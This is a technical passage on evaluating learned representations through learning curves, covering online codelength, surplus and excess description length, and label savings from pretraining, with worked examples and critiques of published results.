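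where p̂ with the subscript t<sub>i</sub> is the probe trained on the first t<sub>i</sub> labels. Each term in the inner sum is the cross-entropy loss on an example that this probe has not trained on. Its expected value is L(t<sub>i</sub>), the height of the learning curve at t<sub>i</sub> labels, so the expected codelength is

$$t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, L(t_i)$$

Here are the costs for two made-up representations, A and B:

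| Labels already sent | Labels in the next block | Loss, A | Bits, A | Loss, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.70 | 5.6 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Total | 64 | | 32.4 | | 34.8 |

On a plot with a linear axis, each row is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss. With one label per block, the rectangles are so thin that their total area is the area under the curve.

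Without a probe, encoding the 64 labels would take 64 bits, so representation A compresses them by a factor of about two. That factor can be misleading if the classes are unbalanced. When one message in ten is spam, a code based only on this proportion uses 0.47 bits per label, so it compresses the labels by a factor of 2.1 without any representation.

### The area on a logarithmic plot

Learning curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the area that a reader sees there isn't the codelength. Changing the variable from n to ln n gives

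$$\int L(n)\, dn = \int L(n)\, n \; d(\ln n)$$

so the codelength weights the loss at each n by n itself. In the example above, the last four blocks have equal widths on a logarithmic axis. Over those blocks, A's average height is 0.61 and B's is 0.54, so B's curve has the smaller visible area. But A has the shorter code, because half of the labels are in the last block, where A's loss is lower.

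Some researchers choose how much weight to give each training-set size, as Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) did in *oLMpics*, a set of tests for pretrained language models. Whitney and colleagues describe the *oLMpics* score as a weighted average of the validation loss at various training-set sizes. Online codelength divided by n is also a weighted average, with weights proportional to block widths. Other weights can suit a researcher who mostly cares about small training sets, but the result is no longer a number of bits, and scores with different weights or training-set sizes aren't comparable.

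### Coarse blocks lengthen the code

Retraining after every label would take too long, so researchers retrain only at the start of each block of labels, with blocks that grow with n. Alice uses the same probe for the whole block, though by the end she could have trained a better one. The rectangles therefore extend above a falling curve.

Suppose the loss falls as n<sup>−1/2</sup> and each training-set size is double the one before. For the block from n to 2n, the rectangle has area n × n<sup>−1/2</sup> = √n, while the true area under the curve is 2(√(2n) − √n), or about 0.83√n, so the code is about 21% too long. If each size is r times the previous one, the ratio of the rectangle to the true area is (√r + 1)/2. Kantamneni and colleagues used a grid with r = 1.39, which gives an excess of 9%.

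The excess is also larger when the loss falls faster. For a loss that falls as 1/n, doubling the sizes makes the code 44% too long, so coarse blocks penalise the representation with the steeper curve more. Averaging the losses at the two ends of each block reduces the 21% excess to 3%. This estimates the area better, but the result is no longer the length of a code that Alice could send.

### Real labels and random labels

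Researchers began using online codelength to measure representations partly because accuracy did not reliably distinguish real tasks from random ones. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging with representations from layer 1 of ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 points for a linear probe and 4.5 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

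With a hidden layer of only ten units, the network's accuracy was still 97.2% on real parts of speech but fell from 92.8% to 80.6% on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably help on either task. So a researcher could separate real from random labels, but only after searching for suitable settings.

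Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with codelength. They used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, which has about 950,000 labelled words and 45 tags. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, and each further block roughly doubled the total sent, so in the last step a probe trained on half of the words encoded the labels of the other half. These are their results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

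| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense because a random label depends only on the word, while the real part of speech can depend on the sentence. The random labels still needed 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones, since the probe had to train on many words before it could predict their labels.

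Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random labels than for real ones with eight of the ten probes, but the code for random labels was always longer, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. The codelength for real labels varied little across probes, from 87 to 96 kilobits on layer 1 and from 107 to 116 on layer 2. It varied more for random labels, from 477 to 790 kilobits on layer 1.

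Layers 1 and 2 show that codelengths can differ when accuracies barely do. With one random seed, layer 1 had the higher accuracy, 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 did, 97.48% to 97.38%. Layer 1's code was clearly shorter with all five seeds. However, codelength differs from accuracy in two ways, since it uses the loss and also adds it up over training-set sizes. A fairer test of the area would compare it with the loss of a probe trained on all the data.

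The shorter code for layer 1 also does not settle whether it represents parts of speech better than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that layer 1 may simply make the word easier to recognise, which helps a probe guess its part of speech. The codelengths fit that explanation, since layer 1 has the shorter code for random labels as well as real ones.

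### Where the model cost comes in

An online code has to pay for the probe's early mistakes. Voita and Titov treat this as the cost of the model, which they estimate by subtracting the final probe's cross-entropy from the online codelength. They compared it with a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights explicitly. Its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) + n\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ell(w)\big]$$

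Here p<sub>0</sub> is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, q is the distribution that Alice learns from the labels, and ℓ(w) is the average loss, in bits per label, of a probe with weights w. The first term measures how far q is from p<sub>0</sub> and gives the number of bits needed to encode the weights. A weight that Alice can leave imprecise takes fewer bits.

The two methods gave similar totals. For layer 1, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. Training also removed hidden units that took more bits to describe than they saved, so the size of the remaining network also measures how hard the labels were to learn. The network started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers and kept 55 and 35 for real parts of speech, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones.

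### Trained and untrained models

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. They used seven tasks. Besides parts of speech, the tasks were to label types of phrase, grammatical dependencies, names of people and places, and semantic roles (such as who did an action), to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and to classify the relation between two words. These are the results for layer 1, with codelengths in kilobits and layer 0 for comparison:

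| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, layer 0 | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrases | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 94.0% | 90.3% | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Names | 95.0% | 93.5% | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% | 84.4% | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 60 | 51 | 65 |
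| Relations | 75.2% | 69.1% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The untrained model needs a longer code on every task. On parts of speech its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower, but its code is 53% longer.

Much of that contrast comes from looking at accuracy instead of error. The untrained model's error rate on parts of speech is 4.3%, almost double the trained model's 2.2%. For names, the untrained model's error rate and codelength are both about 30% higher. Anyone comparing error rates would have noticed these differences without computing a codelength.

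Voita and Titov also conclude that the untrained model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. They measure the gain by the compression factor, which is the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the online code. Compared with layer 0, however, the untrained model saves 62% as many bits as the trained one on parts of speech and 68% on dependencies, but only 12% on phrases and 9% on semantic roles. On coreference, its code is longer than layer 0's.

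### Codelength depends on how many labels there are

If some uncertainty about the labels remains even with unlimited training data, each new label lengthens the code, so the codelength grows without limit as the number of labels n increases. A codelength is only meaningful for a particular n, and the ranking of two representations can reverse when n changes. Whitney and colleagues raised this objection to using codelength to measure a representation.

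When two learning curves cross, the ranking by codelength reverses at a larger number of labels than the ranking by loss, because the area also includes the losses at all smaller sizes. For example, if two representations have the loss curves 0.1 n<sup>−0.25</sup> and 0.8 n<sup>−0.5</sup>, the curves cross at 4,096 labels, but the areas under them only become equal at 20,736. Between those sizes, the second representation has the lower loss but the longer codelength. Similarly, in Whitney and colleagues' comparison of representations of handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had a lower loss at 31,936 labels than one on the eight-number compressed representation, but its codelength was still slightly higher (5,002 nats against 4,898).

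A codelength can therefore be the wrong measure for someone who only wants the best final probe. It is more suitable when the loss on every prediction matters, such as when a probe has to make predictions while the labels are still coming in.

### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues' alternative is to choose a target loss ε and count only the loss above it. Surplus description length (SDL) is

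$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The surplus is the area below the learning curve and above a horizontal line at height ε. Once the curve has fallen below the line, further labels add nothing to the surplus. For representation A in the spam example, a target of 0.5 bits gives a surplus of 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 5.2 bits.

If the curve hasn't reached the target by the largest measured n, the sum so far is only a lower bound, and Whitney and colleagues mark it with ">". These are their results for predicting parts of speech from ELMo, with a target loss of 0.1:

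| Measure and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| SDL, 461 | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| Codelength, 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL, 474,838 | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

Layer 0 has the shortest codelength of the three with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. SDL gives no ranking at 461 labels, because none of the probes has reached the target. At 474,838 labels, layer 1 has the smallest SDL, and its advantage over layer 2 is much larger than by codelength, because SDL leaves out the 0.1 per label that both codelengths include.

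Layer 0 never reached the target, so its SDL should be its codelength minus 0.1 per label. That comes to 44,920, but the reported value is 40,883. The mismatch is nearly as large as the gap between layers 1 and 2, so the order of these surpluses is more reliable than their sizes. Whitney and colleagues also used a looser rule for the ">" mark in their tables than in their published algorithm, which removes the mark only when the measured loss is at most half the target. The final losses on layers 1 and 2 were 0.08 and 0.09, so the algorithm would have marked every entry in the table as a lower bound.

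Two lower bounds, or a lower bound and a finite value, often can't be ranked. On the digits, the pixels had an SDL of 1,837 and the compressed representation had one above 1,705. The compressed representation might reach the target after a few thousand more labels, or it might never reach it and have an infinite SDL.

### Choosing the target

SDL no longer depends on the size of the dataset once the curve reaches the target, but it still depends on the target. In the spam example, B has the smaller surplus for a target of 0.5 bits (2.8 bits, compared with 5.2 for A). For a target of 0.4 bits, A's surplus is 8.4 bits, while B's is already 9.2 and still growing.

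Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε from the design of the system, if there is one. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target, which guarantees that a good enough predictor exists.

They also define a version of SDL in which the target is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. This version is unbounded for many ordinary probes, although they describe it as bounded. For a well-specified probe with d weights, the loss is approximately d/(2n) nats above that target, so the surplus is approximately d/2 + d/4 + d/6 and so on, which grows as (d/2) ln n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds about 1.15 nats per weight. The surplus is guaranteed to be finite only if the target is strictly above the curve's floor.

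### How precise is an estimate of SDL?

Whitney and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their estimate. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the largest training set has M examples, and the experimenter draws K datasets, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

$$M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2K}}$$

provided that the curve reaches the target before M. With M = 1,000, K = 8 and δ = 0.05, this is about 814. SDL can't be more than 1,000 in this case, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Eight is the number of random seeds in the experiment on digits. With four seeds, as in the part-of-speech experiment, the bound is 1,151, which is more than the largest possible value. Reducing it to 100 would take about 530 datasets.

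The theorem also gives a condition for trusting that an estimate isn't just a lower bound. For a target of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stated condition requires at least 150 datasets. But the proof mistakenly uses a margin of ε where the algorithm allows only ε/2. Correcting this raises the number to about 600.

The real errors are probably much smaller, because the theorem describes an algorithm that tests each probe on a single example, while the experiments used a whole test set. The theorem also allows for the worst case, in which the errors at all training-set sizes are large and have the same sign. A bootstrap over training draws and test examples would give a more useful interval.

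### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning, which means training a language model's own weights further on labelled examples. They ask whether fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one. This matters for safety because someone might be able to bring out a hidden capability with only a few examples.

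The model predicts each batch of labels before training on it, and the sum of these losses over the first pass through the data is the online codelength. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what the labels would cost at the final model's test loss:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \text{online codelength} - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

If the probe on representation A has a test loss of 0.30 bits after training on all 64 labels, its EDL is 32.4 − 64 × 0.30 = 13.2 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret this as the amount of generalisable information the model has absorbed from the labels.

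They compare EDL with a version of SDL that also stops at n labels and subtracts the best loss that the type of model could achieve, L\*. In practice L\* is usually unknown, while the test loss is easy to measure. The two quantities are related by

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \mathrm{SDL} - n\,(L_{\text{test}} - L^*)$$

so EDL is never larger than this SDL. If L\* is 0.20 in the example, SDL is 19.6 bits.

Donoway and colleagues say that EDL converges to SDL with infinite data, but their theorem shows only that the difference divided by n goes to zero. The difference itself needn't shrink. For example, if a probe's loss is d/(2n) above L\*, the difference stays at d/2 nats.

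A similar measure doesn't need a test set. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the final model's loss on the training labels instead and call the result the prequential regret. But a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred labels can usually fit its training labels almost perfectly. The subtracted loss would then be close to zero, so the regret would be nearly the whole codelength.

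### Eliciting or teaching?

According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a capability, and may rise at first when fine-tuning teaches one. They base this on toy models. In one, the learner has to choose among a few rules it already knows, and a single well-chosen example can rule out all but one. In another, the task consists of many separate concepts, and the learner can't predict a concept until it has seen an example of it. With 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to see them all.

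EDL per example is roughly the average height of the learning curve up to n, minus its height at n. For a loss that falls as n<sup>−1/2</sup>, the average height is 2n<sup>−1/2</sup>, so EDL per example is n<sup>−1/2</sup> and falls from the start. If the curve begins with a plateau, the average and current heights are equal at first, so EDL per example starts near zero and rises when the loss begins to drop. In the model with separate concepts, EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, assuming that known concepts have zero loss and unknown ones all have the same loss.

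A rising EDL per example is therefore evidence of a plateau, but a plateau can have other causes. Tasks with a separate output format are even harder to interpret, because a model may learn the format first and the capability later. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer to avoid this.

They prove that EDL is non-negative on average, assuming that no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. That assumption fails if the model overfits. They argue that EDL should be about zero with random labels, because memorising the training labels doesn't improve the test loss. But memorising can make the test loss much worse, which can make EDL strongly negative. On random yes-or-no labels, a model that gives 99% probability to one answer on every new example has a test loss of about 3.3 bits, instead of the 1 bit it would get by giving each answer 50%.

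Donoway and colleagues leave the experiments to a companion paper. They report that the predicted patterns appeared there in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and that teaching a model a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed for a new task by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Probes may use different features as n grows

A low loss at small n and a low loss at large n may come from different features of the same input. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by comparing the cost of whole rules. A rule costs C bits to describe, plus ℓ bits for each of the n labels. A simple rule has a small C, and an accurate rule has a small ℓ. The learner should switch from a simple rule to a more accurate one at

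$$n = \frac{C_{\text{accurate}} - C_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{accurate}}}$$

They estimated C from the area between a learning curve and its final loss, and tested the theory by training a network to decide whether pictured digits were at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. The network relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger.

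The network didn't always learn the more robust feature when it had more data. In another experiment, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit's shape, and a watermark showed how to interpret the colour. There were 100 watermarks to memorise. The network relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, but with enough data it switched to the watermark, which would fail on pictures with new watermarks.

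Across all settings, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed features gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. The experiments trained small networks from scratch on the pictures, so they don't show that probes on language-model activations behave the same way. If such probes do, two points on one learning curve could come from probes that detect different features. Testing the probes on data where the label is no longer linked to the simpler feature would reveal this difference.

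## How many labels does one representation save over another?

To compare two representations by the labels they need, choose a level of performance and find the training-set size at which each one reaches it. Whitney and colleagues call this size the epsilon sample complexity. For a target loss ε, it is

$$n(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

On the plot, this is the point where a horizontal line at height ε meets the learning curve. The label saving of representation A over representation B is the ratio of two such sizes:

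$$S(\varepsilon) = \frac{n_B(\varepsilon)}{n_A(\varepsilon)}$$

A saving of 5 means a probe on A needs one label where a probe on B needs five. A value below 1 means B needs fewer. The target can also be an accuracy of 95% or an AUROC of 0.9. Some papers instead give the percentage of labels saved, which makes large savings look alike even though 80% is a factor of 5, 90% a factor of 10 and 99% a factor of 100.

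### Horizontal and vertical gaps

Suppose A needs a quarter as many labels as B at every target. On a logarithmic axis, A's curve is then B's curve moved to the left by a fixed amount. The vertical gap between the curves doesn't stay fixed. Here B's loss is 0.05 + 0.5 n<sup>−0.5</sup>:

| Labels | 25 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
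| Gap | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |

At 10,000 labels the gap is too small for most experiments to detect, but B would still need 40,000 labels to match A.

A narrowing gap in scores is poor evidence that the saving in labels is shrinking. In *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA* (2026), a paper on contactless sensing of heart and breathing signals, a pretrained network led a supervised one by 7.6 points with about 1% of the labels and by 1.4 points with all of them. Those two gaps are compatible with a constant saving. In another setup from the same paper, the supervised network was ahead with all the labels, so the saving fell below 1 for the highest scores.

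The opposite mistake is to dismiss a small vertical gap between two flat curves. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters from 15 checkpoints of its pretraining. He fitted a law of the form

$$L = M\, f^{-\beta} + E$$

where f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the floor, and M falls as pretraining gets longer. Because β and E don't depend on the checkpoint, the saving is the same at every target, and halving M is worth a factor of 2<sup>1/β</sup> in data. For a cat's genome, β was 0.228 and the factor is 21. For mathematics papers, β was 0.059 and the factor is about 126,000. Moving that β by its standard error of 0.01 in either direction changes the factor to 23,000 or 1.4 million. Barnett's largest fine-tuning sets were only 110 times the size of the smallest, so no measurement could have confirmed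 a saving that large.

Labels can also serve as a common unit for gains on different scores. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra positive examples, starting from 1 to 10 real ones. Twofold upsampling raised AUROC by 0.026 and the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.104, averaged over their five best probes. They describe this as roughly equivalent to doubling the number of real examples. Tenfold and twentyfold upsampling did worse, so the equivalence doesn't extend to larger amounts.

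### The digits at a loss of 0.1

In Whitney and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the probe on the CIFAR features needed 3,395 labels to get below a loss of 0.1 nats, while the probe on the raw pixels needed 31,936, or 9.4 times as many.

The reported 9.4-fold saving is less precise than it looks. They used 20 log-spaced sizes from 10 to 50,000, each 1.57 times the one before, and reported the first size at which the measured loss was below the target. If both curves fall steadily and we ignore noise, each curve crosses the target between the reported size and the one before it. That is between 2,168 and 3,395 labels for the CIFAR curve, and between about 20,400 and 31,936 for the pixel curve. The true saving then lies between about 6 (20,400/3,395) and 15 (31,936/2,168). The reported 9.4 is five steps of the grid, and the nearest other values this method could have given are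 6.0 and 14.7.

Noise can also affect the estimated saving. The loss for pixels at 31,936 labels is 0.10 after rounding, so it only just met the target. A slightly higher measured loss there would have given only a lower bound on the saving.

### Narrowing the range

The cheapest improvement is to interpolate. If the loss is L<sub>1</sub> at n<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> at n<sub>2</sub>, and the target lies between them, a straight line on the logarithmic axis gives

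$$\ln n(\varepsilon) \approx \ln n_1 + \frac{L_1 - \varepsilon}{L_1 - L_2}\,\ln\frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

For example, if the pixels' loss were 0.120 at 20,400 labels and 0.098 at 31,936, the crossing would be at about 30,700. Most learning curves lie below the straight line between two of their points, so interpolation puts the crossing at slightly too many labels. This happens for both representations, so much of the error cancels in the ratio.

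A researcher can also train more probes between the two sizes on either side of the target. Ten sizes spread evenly over one step of the digit grid, including its ends, would be 5% apart. Whitney and colleagues describe a second grid of this kind for their part-of-speech experiment, where ELMo's layer 1 reached a loss of 0.1 with 237,967 labels and layer 2 with 474,838. However, these sizes are almost exactly a factor of two apart and close to a quarter and a half of the dataset, so they look like neighbouring points on a grid that doubles at each step. If so, the true saving could be a factor of anywhere between 1 and 4.

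Whitney and colleagues also give a search algorithm with a guarantee. It accepts a training-set size only if the measured loss is at most half the target. For a target of 0.1, two rounds of search and 95% confidence, it needs about 1,340 training draws at every size it tests. If the loss falls as n<sup>−0.5</sup> towards zero, reaching half the target takes four times as many labels as reaching the target. The result is an upper bound on the epsilon sample complexity, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't bound the saving.

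No grid, however fine, removes the noise in the loss. For a power law with floor α and exponent γ, an error of δ in the measured loss moves the crossing by a factor of about

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|\gamma|\,(\varepsilon - \alpha)}\right)$$

With γ = −0.5, an error of 0.002 changes the estimated number of labels by a factor of 1.2 if the target is 0.02 above the floor, and by a factor of 2.2 if it is 0.005 above. A measured saving is therefore less reliable when the curve is flatter at the target.

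*Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (2026) shows how to put an interval on a saving in labels. The saving depends on how few labelled trials a pretrained model needs to match the AUROC of a baseline trained on all of them. Both models are trained on the same subsets, and the number of trials needed is interpolated on a logarithmic axis. The interval is the middle 95% of the savings from 20,000 bootstrap resamples. Any resample in which the pretrained model never matches the baseline ranks below every saving, because dropping it would bias the interval in the pretrained model's favour. If such resamples make up more than 2.5% of the total, the interval has no lower end, and the data don't rule out that the pretrained model falls short of the baseline even with all the labels. The paper likewise keeps in its pooled result the one subject whose model never matched the baseline.

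### When a representation never reaches the target

If n<sub>max</sub> is the largest training-set size tested, there are four possible results:

| A reaches the target | B reaches the target | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | n<sub>B</sub>/n<sub>A</sub>, with an interval |
| Yes | No | More than n<sub>max</sub>/n<sub>A</sub> |
| No | Yes | Less than n<sub>B</sub>/n<sub>max</sub> |
| No | No | No saving at this target |

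The eight-number compressed representation of the digits still had a loss above 0.1 at 31,936 labels, so the CIFAR features' saving over it is more than 9.4. This lower bound equals their saving over the pixels.

We also get only a lower bound on the saving when the better option has already passed the target at the smallest size tested. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compares pretrained models with a randomly initialised network at classifying critical infrastructure in satellite images. With 30% of the labels, four fine-tuned pretrained models beat the score of 0.392 that the untrained network reached with all the labels. The pretrained models therefore reduce the labels needed for that score by a factor of at least 3.3, but we can't tell how much larger the factor is without results for smaller training sets.

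The definition uses the first size at which the curve meets the target, but this may be a temporary dip caused by noise. The curve may then rise again and not meet the target consistently until much later. It is safer to report the smallest size at which the curve meets the target and continues to meet it at every larger measured size.

### Choosing the target

As with SDL, the best target comes from the use of the probe. In Whitney and colleagues' example, an object detector only has to be right on 80% of video frames, so the target is an error of 0.2. Without such a requirement, any single target is somewhat arbitrary, because savings at different targets can disagree a lot. Suppose A's loss is 0.05 + 0.5 n<sup>−0.5</sup> and B's is 0.08 + 0.5 n<sup>−0.5</sup>, so that only the floors differ:

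| Target loss | Labels, A | Labels, B | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 625 | 6.3 |
| 0.085 | 205 | 10,000 | 49 |
| 0.08 | 278 | Never | Infinite |

Someone who wanted to make A look good could pick a target just above B's floor.

If the curves cross, which representation saves labels depends on the target loss. Of the two crossing curves from earlier sections, 0.1 n<sup>−0.25</sup> and 0.8 n<sup>−0.5</sup>, the first reaches a loss of 0.05 with 16 labels and the second with 256, so the first saves a factor of 16. For a loss of 0.005 they need 160,000 and 25,600 labels, so the second saves a factor of 6.3. Similarly, on the digits, the compressed representation was far ahead of the pixels at 60 labels, but the pixels reached a loss of 0.1 first.

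When the target accuracy is close to a plateau, a small change in the target can greatly change the number of labels needed. In *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026), probes on a frozen image encoder reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels, and the curve was essentially flat after that. A target slightly above 90.1% might take all 50,000 labels or be out of reach.

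The neural-interface and satellite studies use the baseline's final score as the target. This guarantees that the baseline reaches the target, but the target changes whenever the dataset grows. Relative targets, such as Checkervarty's half-gain size, favour a representation that levels off early at a poor score.

It is usually best to plot the saving against the target over the range both curves reach, and to mark the targets where only a bound is available.

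### Savings from pretraining

The best-known measurements of label savings are from 2020 and 2021. They involve fine-tuning rather than frozen representations, but the same methods apply to both.

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, pretrained image networks without labels in four ways and fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of labelled images. They used rendered pictures of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, which gave them as many labels as they wanted. If a pretrained network reaches some accuracy with n labels and a network trained from scratch needs n̂, they define the utility of pretraining as

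$$U(n) = \frac{\hat n}{n} - 1$$

which is the label saving minus one. If the pretrained network needs 100 labels and the other needs 500, the utility is 4.

Utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels increased. It reached zero before accuracy levelled off, so the saving in labels disappeared while both networks were still improving. Newell and Deng infer that pretraining mainly reduced overfitting. If pretraining had helped the optimiser find better solutions, some benefit should have remained with plenty of labels.

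They greyed out the parts of their plots where they couldn't calculate a utility. If the network trained from scratch reaches its best accuracy at 100,000 labels, the highest utility they can measure at 50,000 labels is 1, however good the pretrained network is. The right-hand side of the plot can therefore show only small savings.

Their results are also a reason not to apply fine-tuning savings to probes. The pretraining method AMDIM gave the best linear-probe accuracy on seven of eight datasets, but its utility in fine-tuning was consistently lower than that of two other methods. One of those, which trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, had a probe accuracy of 33% on the hardest dataset, compared with AMDIM's 75%.

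In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured savings in characters of unlabeled Python code. They trained some language models on Python from scratch and pretrained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

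When Python was scarce, the transferred data D<sub>T</sub> followed

$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{0.38}$$

where D<sub>F</sub> is the fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is 19,000. With ten times as much Python, D<sub>T</sub> grows by a factor of 1.5, but its ratio to D<sub>F</sub> falls by a factor of 6.6. So pretraining is worth more characters and a smaller multiple at the same time. The formula gives a multiple of about 470 for the 40-million-parameter example, half of what they read off the plot, so these numbers are rough.

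With abundant Python data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pretraining left the weights at a poor starting point, though they didn't test whether better tuning would fix it. They also found the transferred data hard to estimate in this range, because the curves nearly coincide and a tiny change in loss moves the crossing a long way.

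### How many examples is a prompt worth?

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, avoided choosing one target by averaging over many. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. One added a new output layer for the labels, and the other put the task into a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. They took the band of scores that both learning curves covered, measured the area between the curves within it, and divided by the band's height. This gives the average horizontal gap in examples:

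| Task | Examples a prompt is worth |
|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 752 ± 46 |
| RTE (a smaller version of the MNLI task) | 282 ± 34 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | −424 ± 74 |

On WiC, results were worse with the prompt. The ranges come from leaving out each method's four runs one at a time. The resulting combinations share most of their runs, so the ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

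A difference in examples is harder to interpret than a ratio. A lead of 3,506 examples is a saving by a factor of eight for someone with 500 examples, but by a factor of only 1.04 for someone with 100,000. Averaging the differences also gives most weight to the top of the band. If the better method always needs half as many examples, the gap is 10 examples where it needs 10, and 10,000 where it needs 10,000. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would avoid this.

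Any average over a band also depends on the vertical scale. Le Scao and Rush found that giving more weight to gains near the top raised the prompt's advantage on MNLI and lowered it on BoolQ. The saving at a single target doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling the axis moves the curves and the target together.

### Reweighted representations of molecules

*Property-Specific Molecular Representations via Feature-Space Transfer Compression* (Banjafar and von Rudorff, 2026) is closer to probing, since it trains a simple regression on fixed representations. The regression predicts properties of small molecules from long lists of features. For each property, Banjafar and von Rudorff learned a weight for every feature from approximate calculations that take little compute, and removed features whose weights fell to nearly zero. They then trained the regression on accurate labels.

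Reweighting saved the most labels when predicting the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly a molecule's charge is distributed, from cMBDF, a representation with 1,880 features. With 256 accurate labels, the reweighted version matched the original with more than four times as many. For energy and heat capacity, the reweighted curve ran roughly parallel to the original, so reweighting reduced the number of labels needed by a nearly constant factor of about two. For the dipole moment, the reweighted curve was steeper than the original, so the saving grew with the number of labels.

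These results also show that the vertical gap between two learning curves is a poor guide to how many labels are saved. With 1,024 labels, reweighting cut the error by about 20% for energy and 10% for the dipole moment, but it saved 53% of the labels for energy and 81% for the dipole moment, or factors of 2.1 and 5.3. The original's learning curve for the dipole moment is so flat that a 10% improvement takes many more labels. The factor of 5.3 is less certain than the factor of four at 256 labels, because it implies that the original would need about 5,400 labels, and the published curves stop at 2,048.

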